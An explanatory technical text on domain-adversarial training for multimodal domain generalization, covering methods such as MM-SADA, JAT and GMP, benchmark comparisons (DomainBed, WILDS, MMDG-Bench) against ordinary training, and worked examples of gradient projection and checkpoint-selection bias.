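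MM-SADA also trains the encoders on a task that needs no action labels. A small classifier receives frames and motion, either from the same action or from two different ones, and predicts whether they match. This task uses videos from both kitchens, so the encoders learn relations between appearance and motion that hold in both. Training starts with this task and the labelled actions, and the discriminators are added after a third of the iterations.

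The table gives percent accuracy in the new kitchen, averaged over the six pairs of kitchens. The last two columns give each stream's accuracy before the system combined the streams.

| Training | Both streams | Colour frames | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source kitchen only | 45.5 | 37.4 | 47.7 |
| With discriminators | 49.4 | 41.5 | 48.2 |
| With discriminators and the matching task | 50.3 | 43.9 | 49.3 |

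Without adaptation, the motion stream alone was more accurate than the motion and colour streams together. MM-SADA's discriminators and matching task mainly improved the colour stream, and the combination then became more accurate than motion alone. The discriminators contributed most of the gain, as the matching task without them reached 47.9%. A system trained on labelled videos from the new kitchen reached 69.5%, so MM-SADA closed only a fifth of the gap between the unadapted system and this one.

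For one pair of kitchens, the discriminators lowered accuracy from 56.3% to 53.7%, while the matching task alone raised it to 57.4%. Aligning features across kitchens can force mistakes when actions occur at different rates in each, as they do here, but Munro and Damen did not test whether this caused the drop. Halving the discriminators' weight in the full method raised its accuracy on that pair from 56.1% to 56.9%, but a user could not have known to do this without labels from the new kitchen.

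The survey *Advances in Multimodal Adaptation and Generalization* (2025) describes a later extension of adversarial learning to sequences, which also aims to make the way features change over time independent of the domain.

### Discriminators on the combined features

Removing domain information from each stream separately does not always remove it from their combination. Suppose the colour feature and the motion feature are each +1 or −1, equally often in every kitchen, but the two always have the same sign in one kitchen and opposite signs in another. A discriminator that receives only one feature can do no better than guess, while one that receives both can identify the kitchen every time from their product. An action classifier that uses both features could come to depend on this difference between kitchens.

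In *Towards Robust Multimodal Domain Generalization via Modality-Domain Joint Adversarial Training*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2025) present JAT, a domain generalization method that trains three discriminators on the features of the individual streams and the combined features. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, describe JAT as placing gradient reversal layers at both levels. JAT also measures how stable each stream is across the source domains and gives less stable streams less influence on the result.

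When it was published, JAT had the best results on EPIC-Kitchens and on HAC, a set of videos in which humans, animals and cartoon characters perform the same seven actions. It used 75.2% fewer parameters than earlier methods. The paper also derives what it presents as the first error bound for domain generalization with several streams.

JAT is also meant to suppress patterns that differ between the streams, which is more debatable. Dong, Nejjar and colleagues (2023) argue in *SimMMDG* that mapping different streams into the same feature space makes a model generalize worse. Their method divides each stream's features into a part shared with the other streams and a part specific to that stream. For example, the sound of running water can reveal that someone is washing a plate when the sink is out of view. A model that kept only what sound and picture have in common would lose that clue.

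### When the task and the discriminator disagree

A weight that helps the classifier can also help the discriminator, and the two losses then push it in opposite directions. For the weights of one stream's encoder, let g_c be the gradient of the label loss and g_d the reversed gradient of the domain loss, including λ. Ordinary domain-adversarial training updates these weights using the sum g_c + g_d. The gradients conflict when g_c·g_d is negative, and the larger gradient can then cancel most of the progress on the other gradient's objective.

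*Balancing Multimodal Domain Generalization via Gradient Modulation and Projection* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GMP that first rescales the gradients of each stream and then removes conflicts between them. The rescaling addresses a known problem: when streams are trained together, the one that learns fastest can hold back the others. Older methods slow down the stream that classifies best. In a test on EPIC-Kitchens with video and audio, two of these methods raised accuracy by 1.4 and 1.7 points in the training kitchens, but by only 0.7 and 0.4 points in unseen kitchens. A stream can classify familiar kitchens well because it has learned details that do not carry over to others.

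GMP therefore measures classification and domain invariance separately. For each stream, it calculates the average probability that the stream's own features give to the correct class and to the correct domain. It then compares the two streams. If one is better than the other at an objective by a ratio r > 1, GMP multiplies its gradient for that objective by

1 − tanh(αr),

where α controls the strength of the reduction. The weaker stream keeps its full gradient.

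Suppose video gives the correct class an average probability of 0.7 and audio gives it 0.5, so video is ahead by a ratio of 1.4. Video also gives the correct domain a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for audio, so audio reveals less about the domain and is ahead on that measure by a ratio of 1.6. With α = 0.5, GMP multiplies video's label gradient by 0.40 and audio's domain gradient by 0.34. Training then focuses on each stream's weakness, which is removing information about the kitchen for video and recognizing the action for audio. The rule is abrupt, since even a slight lead cuts a stream's gradient to 0.54 of its size.

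If the rescaled gradients of a stream still conflict, GMP protects the weaker objective. It removes from the stronger objective's gradient the part that points against the weaker one's. When classification is stronger, the new label gradient is

g_c′ = g_c − (g_c·g_d / ‖g_d‖²) g_d,

which is perpendicular to g_d. When hiding the domain is stronger, g_c and g_d change places in the formula.

For example, let g_c = (2, 1) and g_d = (−1, 1), so g_c·g_d = −1. The table gives the inner product of the combined gradient with each of the original gradients, g_c and g_d, which is the rate at which a small step improves the corresponding objective.

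| Update | Combined gradient | Progress on the label | Progress on hiding the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| Label gradient projected | (0.5, 2.5) | 3.5 | 2 |
| Domain gradient projected | (1.4, 2.2) | 5 | 0.8 |

Projecting the label gradient doubles the progress on hiding the domain but reduces progress on the label by an eighth. Projecting the domain gradient instead protects progress on the label. In GMP, the choice depends on the stream's classification ratio divided by its invariance ratio. For the video stream above, classification is stronger, so GMP would project the label gradient.

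Both ratios compare one stream with the other, so with two streams the result for audio is always the inverse of the result for video. If label prediction and domain invariance conflict in both streams, GMP will prioritize label prediction in one and domain invariance in the other, even if both streams classify badly.

GMP raised accuracy in unseen domains from 55.06% to 57.36% on EPIC-Kitchens and from 61.86% to 64.91% on HAC, averaged over five runs. On EPIC-Kitchens, rescaling alone gained 0.9 points and projection alone gained 0.3, so most of the benefit came from using both. Always projecting the same gradient, or protecting the stronger objective, lowered accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens below the baseline, to between 53.9% and 54.6%, but these variants did slightly better than the baseline on HAC.

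A video network trained without audio reached 54.98% accuracy in unseen kitchens, less than a tenth of a point below the baseline that used both. Joint training had also lowered the accuracy of the video part of the system to 48.86%, and GMP raised it to 52.33%. Much of GMP's gain therefore comes from recovering accuracy lost in joint training. Adding GMP to four other methods raised their accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 1.3 to 2.3 on HAC. However, in a later benchmark by Dong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on JAT and GMP, such methods had mostly small advantages over ordinary training.

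### Written reasoning in place of a discriminator

A description of an animal may change less between domains than a picture of the animal does. For example, "an animal with floppy ears, a long muzzle and a collar" could describe both a photograph and a pencil sketch of a dog. Xu and colleagues tested whether generative multimodal models can use such descriptions to generalize to new domains.

They had GPT-4o write a chain of reasoning for each image in four multi-domain datasets, without telling it the correct label. Each chain summarizes the task, describes the picture, reasons about the class, checks that reasoning and gives a conclusion. Xu and colleagues then measured how much the chains and the images differ between the camera locations in Terra Incognita. For each animal, they took the squared distance between the average CLIP vectors at two locations:

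‖ mean of f(x) at location A − mean of f(x) at location B ‖²,

where f is CLIP's image encoder for the pictures and its text encoder for the chains. The average was 0.239 for the images and 0.099 for the chains, a reduction of 59%. Squirrels showed a smaller difference, with 0.176 for the images and 0.115 for the chains.

This comparison matches images of the same animal, so differences in how often each animal appears do not affect it. But a smaller distance does not by itself make the chains a better basis for classification. All the chains follow the same format, which probably brings their vectors closer together whatever the picture shows. If the chains for different animals were also about 2.4 times closer than the images are, they would be no better than the images at separating animals from locations. A fairer test would have divided the distance between locations by the distance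 between animals.

The training results are more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL3-8B on all but one domain of each dataset and tested it on the remaining one. The table gives average accuracy in percent on Terra Incognita and OfficeHome, a dataset of images of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles.

| Training | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 85.1 | 46.8 |
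| Labels only | 89.4 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o's chains only | 88.8 | 64.6 |
| Labels and GPT-4o's chains | 90.6 | 67.2 |
| Labels and chains, then the model's own chains | 91.7 | 70.7 |

Training on chains alone did worse than training on labels. The model had to learn to reproduce a long text before it reached the class name, and many words in GPT-4o's chains, such as details of the background and viewpoint, were hard to predict and not closely tied to the class. Xu and colleagues therefore trained on two tasks at once, naming the class directly and writing the chain. For an image x with label y and a chain of T tokens r₁, …, r_T, the loss is

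−ln p(y | x) − (1/T) Σₜ ln p(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁).

Dividing by T prevents long chains from dominating the training. For the last row of the table, the model also wrote its own chains for the training images, and further training used only those that ended in the correct class. These chains were simpler and easier to learn. Over three rounds, the share that Xu and colleagues rejected on Terra Incognita fell from 39.5% to 14.8%.

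The complete method beat training on labels alone by 2.3 points on OfficeHome and 4.0 on Terra Incognita. The extra rounds of training may explain part of the gain, since adding GPT-4o's chains to the labels without those rounds gained only 1.2 and 0.5 points. The method also helped the older and weaker LLaVA-1.5, whose accuracy on Terra Incognita rose from 62.1% with chains alone to 65.2%.

Unlike training against a domain discriminator, this training does not penalize features that reveal the domain. The model can keep features that distinguish pencil lines from fur, along with those that encode a jaguar's coat pattern, as long as it learns to describe the animal correctly. The quality of the description still depends on the image encoder, so if blur has removed the spots inside the rosettes, any mention of them in the reasoning chain is a guess.

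## How domain-adversarial training compares with ordinary training

Researchers who propose a new version of domain-adversarial training usually report that it beats ordinary training. Part of the gain may come from a better network or more careful tuning. Controlled comparisons rule this out by giving every method the same data, network, number of tuning runs and selection rule. In these comparisons, the advantage usually shrinks to a few points or disappears.

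### Several training domains and no target data

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven image datasets with DomainBed, a test suite they built. They left one domain out of training at a time and tested on it. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives percentage accuracy on the left-out domains, with hyperparameters chosen on held-out data from the training domains.

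| Dataset | Ordinary training | DANN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.5 | −0.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | −0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.7 | +1.3 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.6 | −1.1 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 65.4 | −2.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 48.4 | +1.2 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 38.4 | −2.8 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.4 | −0.6 |

DANN did better than ordinary training on the two datasets whose domains are all photographs, and worse on the three that mix photographs with drawings or other styles. The gain on VLCS and the losses on OfficeHome and DomainNet appear under all three selection rules that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried, but the results on PACS and Terra Incognita switch between gain and loss depending on the rule.

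No other method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average either. One reason is that the baseline had become stronger. Ordinary training reached 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on OfficeHome, while the best published results for any method had been 84.5% and 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the improvement to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

DANN's average was below that of ordinary training under every selection rule. Choosing hyperparameters on withheld training domains gave averages of 61.2% for DANN and 63.8% for ordinary training. Choosing them on data from the test domain gave 68.2% and 68.9%. DANN would appear to beat ordinary training by 1.2 points if DANN were tuned on the test domain and ordinary training on held-out training data.

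### Unlabelled data from the target

DomainBed withholds all target data, whereas Ganin and colleagues designed DANN to use unlabelled target images. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested DANN with such data in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021). WILDS collects shifts from practical applications, such as new hospitals or new camera locations, and the extension added 14.5 million unlabelled examples. The researchers tuned each method on labelled data from domains in neither the training nor the test set.

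The table shows the six datasets on which DANN was run. The unlabelled data came from the target domains, except for the animal photographs, where it came from other cameras. Scores are percentages, apart from the correlations for wealth, and higher is better.

| Task (measure) | Ordinary, no augmentation | Ordinary, augmented | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera locations (macro F1) | 30.6 | 32.2 | 31.9 |
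| Land use in later satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | 33.7 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| Tumours at a new hospital (accuracy) | 70.8 | 82.0 | 68.4 |
| Wealth in new countries (correlation) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Activity of new kinds of molecule (average precision) | 28.3 | not used | 20.4 |
| Product reviews by new users (accuracy for the 10th-percentile user) | 54.2 | not used | 53.3 |

DANN did not beat ordinary training on any of the six tasks. It used the same augmentation as ordinary training on the first four tasks and no augmentation on the last two. The differences for animals and land use are smaller than the variation between runs. DANN did much worse on tumours, but results there also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 7 to 9 points.

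Augmentation alone raised accuracy on the tumour task by 11.2 points. It included random colour changes, which resemble the differences in how hospitals stain tissue. DANN with this augmentation still scored lower than ordinary training without it. On the wealth task, augmentation made no real difference, perhaps because the satellite images have seven colour channels and the standard augmentations are meant for ordinary photographs.

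Other methods did better than DANN with the same unlabelled images, so the images contained useful information that DANN failed to extract. SwAV, which pretrains a network to assign altered copies of an image to the same cluster, reached 91.4% on tumours. Noisy Student, which trains a network on an earlier network's predictions for unlabelled images, reached 86.7% on tumours and 37.8% on land use.

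The running example is an exception, because DANN did beat ordinary training when Sagawa and colleagues used DomainNet's labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches. This makes it unlikely that a faulty implementation caused the poor results on WILDS. It also suggests that the usual tests, which often go from photographs to sketches or between sets of digits, make the method look more useful than it is in other applications.

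### Whether invariance carries over to new domains

A low score on a new domain does not show whether the features or the classifier caused it. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate the two by measuring four error rates for each trained network:

- e₀ is the error on the training domains.
- e₁ is the lowest error on the test domains that any classifier of the same type could achieve with the network's features.
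- e₂ is the test error of a single classifier fitted to the training and test domains together.
- e₃ is the test error of the network's own classifier.

Suppose these error rates are 2%, 5%, 9% and 20% for a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches. Of the 20% error, 5 points arise because the features do not fully separate the animals in the sketches. Another 4 arise because one classifier has to fit all four styles. The remaining 11 arise because training found a classifier that suits the first three styles but not the sketches, although a better one existed for the same features. Measuring e₁ and e₂ requires test labels, so this breakdown can help diagnose failures but not prevent them.

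They measure invariance in a similar way, by training a new classifier to predict the domain and subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from its accuracy. If the classifier can only guess among the three training styles, the result is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, which means perfect invariance. With sketches added and all four styles equally common, a classifier that recognizes every sketch but still guesses among the other three styles has an accuracy of 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Random guessing among four styles gives 1/4, so the measure rises to 0.25, because the features are invariant across the training domains but not when sketches are included.

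Galstyan and colleagues found this pattern on Colored MNIST, where most methods achieved invariance only on the training domains. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset that WILDS also uses, invariance increased on the unseen domains too, but their features became less useful for detecting tumours. This may also help to explain DANN's poor result on tumours in WILDS. When the researchers kept the features fixed and trained only the classifier, even basic methods generalized much better. They suggest putting more effort into the classifier and leaving the features rich.

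### Video, sound and motion

Two benchmarks from 2026, both called MMDG-Bench, test methods that combine several streams of data. The larger one, by Dong and colleagues, compares nine methods, including JAT, which places discriminators on the separate and combined features, and GMP, which also reduces conflicts between gradients. The researchers tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, then chose among these using the training domains. They trained 7,402 networks in total and averaged the final results over three runs.

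The table gives mean accuracy in percent on actions in an unseen kitchen (EPIC-Kitchens) or by an unseen kind of character (HAC). The "target" columns show the accuracy of a model trained on labelled data from the target domain.

| Streams | EPIC, ordinary | EPIC, JAT | EPIC, target | HAC, ordinary | HAC, JAT | HAC, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and audio | 59.78 | 62.98 | 71.05 | 68.93 | 69.75 | 92.81 |
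| Video and motion | 62.88 | 65.50 | 75.58 | 68.11 | 69.31 | 91.95 |
| Audio and motion | 57.32 | 61.42 | 69.17 | 55.60 | 56.50 | 80.26 |
| All three | 63.02 | 65.90 | 74.54 | 67.89 | 69.93 | 91.67 |

JAT beat ordinary training in all eight settings, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. With all three streams, it closed a quarter of the gap between ordinary training and a model trained on target data on EPIC-Kitchens, and about a twelfth on HAC. The smallest gain, on HAC with video and audio, is within the variation between runs. GMP beat ordinary training in seven of the eight settings but scored below JAT in all of them.

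These gains are weak evidence that the discriminators themselves help. JAT also adjusts how much each stream influences the result, and in all eight settings, the best method had no domain discriminator. On EPIC-Kitchens with three streams, for example, SimMMDG, which separates shared from stream-specific features, scored highest at 68.09%.

More varied training data helped more than either adversarial method. With video and audio from one kitchen, ordinary training averaged 51.25% in the other kitchens. With two training kitchens, it reached 59.78%, a gain of 8.5 points, whereas JAT added 3.2 points.

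With one training domain, JAT scored 1.1 to 4.4 points lower than ordinary training in all four HAC settings. A domain discriminator has nothing to distinguish in that case, so the lower scores probably come from other parts of the method.

The results on other tasks are uneven. In diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound at a speed missing from training, ordinary training reached 69.90%, JAT 70.88% and GMP 77.47%, while a model trained at the target speed reached 99.87%. In recognizing positive and negative opinions in English and Chinese video clips, JAT raised accuracy from 65.63% to 66.14% but lowered the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, from 68.18% to 67.53%. GMP was second best on the motor task, but its accuracy on the opinion task was 3.3 points below that of ordinary training.

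JAT was also less robust to corruption on HAC. Defocus blur on the video cut accuracy from 68.93% to 60.14% with ordinary training and from 69.75% to 57.59% with JAT. With wind noise on the audio, accuracy was 68.16% with ordinary training and 66.84% with JAT. JAT had learned to suppress the differences between humans, animals and cartoons, but it was not trained to ignore blur or wind.

When a whole stream is missing, how the two methods compare depends on the task. On HAC, both scored about 67% without sound. Without video, ordinary training scored 28.54% and JAT 27.67%. Randomly masking one stream during ordinary training, a simpler change that Dong and colleagues also tested, raised accuracy without video to 32.68%. JAT did better on the opinion task when models were trained on English clips and tested on Chinese ones. Both methods scored 62.80% with all streams, but without video JAT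 scored 52.52% and ordinary training 44.86%.

### Transformer encoders and better fusion

In the other benchmark, *MMDG-Bench*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary training and JAT with the same encoders and optimizer on all three streams, first with convolutional encoders and then with transformers.

They also improved the way ordinary training combines the streams. Their version aligns features of the same class across streams, learns to reconstruct one stream from another, gives less weight to streams that overfit, and passes information between streams through a narrow attention layer. It does not try to make the features independent of the domain. They tried both processing the streams separately before fusion and fusing them from the start. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

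| Training | HAC, convolutional | HAC, transformer | EPIC, convolutional | EPIC, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.52 | 78.88 | 62.04 | 61.20 |
| JAT | 66.78 | 77.79 | 64.75 | 63.47 |
| Ordinary, better fusion, separate first | 70.17 | 75.82 | 66.33 | 66.39 |
| Ordinary, better fusion, fused first | 71.83 | 79.86 | 65.04 | 65.17 |

Ordinary training with better fusion beat JAT in seven of eight comparisons, sometimes by 3 to 5 points. When Zhan and colleagues then added a penalty on the distance between the domains' feature distributions, accuracy rose by at most 1.3 points and in one case not at all. The penalty uses no discriminator but serves the same purpose as domain-adversarial training.

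With transformers, JAT fell behind ordinary training on HAC, mostly because of the cartoons (58.27% against 61.12%). When Dong and colleagues tested transformers using only video and audio, JAT instead led by 2.9 points on the cartoons and 1.5 on HAC as a whole, but its advantage on EPIC-Kitchens disappeared (56.05% against 56.01%). The benchmarks differ in their streams, encoders and optimizers, any of which could contribute to the conflicting results. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because accuracy on HAC varied by one to two points between runs in Dong and colleagues' tests.

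Changing the encoder had a much larger effect. In Zhan and colleagues' results, transformers raised the accuracy of ordinary training on HAC by 13 points. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, a large CLIP model that had not trained on HAC scored 91.08%, close to the 92.81% of a model trained on the target domain. HAC's domains differ mostly in visual style, and CLIP's pretraining data covers these styles well. The same CLIP model reached only 32.95% on the fine-grained kitchen actions of EPIC-Kitchens, far below ordinary training.

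### Encoders that already know the target

None of these benchmarks trains a CLIP-type encoder with a domain discriminator, so they don't show whether a DANN would improve such an encoder more than equally well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (Tran, Lahni and colleagues, 2026), a small study of text encoders, provides indirect evidence. The researchers froze several pretrained encoders and trained a small network on top to tell positive from negative text. The labelled data were product and restaurant reviews, and the targets were film reviews and financial news. The table gives macro F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

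| Frozen encoder | Films, ordinary | Films, DANN | Finance, ordinary | Finance, DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.309 | 0.389 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 4 billion | 0.928 | 0.910 | 0.632 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8 billion | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.421 | 0.428 |
| FinBERT (pretrained on financial text) | 0.856 | 0.848 | 0.902 | 0.796 |

DANN made little difference on film reviews, which resemble the training data. On financial news, it helped the two smaller general encoders but harmed FinBERT. Tran and colleagues explain that FinBERT's features already suit financial text, and gradient reversal pushes the small network to discard what is specific to that domain. If CLIP behaves the same way, a discriminator would be least useful for sketches and might help more with satellite images.

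The financial results are uncertain, however, because the test set has only 93 examples and the scores for every encoder except the largest come from a single run. FinBERT's drop of 0.106 corresponds to roughly ten answers. For the largest encoder, the training schedule mattered more than the discriminator. With DANN and two other adaptation losses, the encoder scored 0.428 when adapted directly to financial news and 0.944 when adapted to film reviews first.

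### Choosing a checkpoint with target labels

A recent medical study shows how the choice of checkpoint, a saved state of the network during training, can affect the comparison. In *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) adapted a DANN from each of five chest X-ray datasets to each of the others. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random pneumonia image higher than a random normal one. The average AUC over the 20 pairs was 0.866 with DANN and 0.830 with a model trained on the source and applied to the target without adaptation.

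Each DANN score is the network's highest score on the target's evaluation images during training, which lasted up to 30 passes through the data. Hossain and colleagues describe this rule only for the adapted models. They chose it to find out what adaptation can achieve, and they note that it does not estimate how well a deployed model would perform, because its users would have no target labels for choosing the checkpoint.

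Taking the best of many scores raises the result even if training brings no improvement. Suppose a model's AUC on the target varies randomly around 0.83 between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of ten independent checkpoints would average about 0.83 + 1.54 × 0.02 = 0.861. This gain of 0.031 is most of the reported difference between 0.830 and 0.866. Real checkpoints resemble their neighbours, so the effect of chance would be smaller.

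Domain-adversarial training is especially prone to this problem because target accuracy can rise early and then decline, as Zhao and colleagues observed on digits. Reporting only the best checkpoint hides this decline, and source accuracy, which a user can measure, may keep improving during it. A fair comparison would either stop both methods at a fixed point or choose their checkpoints without target labels, as Sagawa and colleagues did.

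The choice of datasets affected the X-ray results more than adaptation did. Mean AUC ranged from 0.762 for the hardest target to 0.968 for the easiest. Sources whose normal and pneumonia images had overlapping features tended to give better results on other datasets than sources with clearly separated classes. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from five datasets, but it fits the original digit experiments, in which adaptation worked from SVHN to MNIST but not from MNIST to SVHN.
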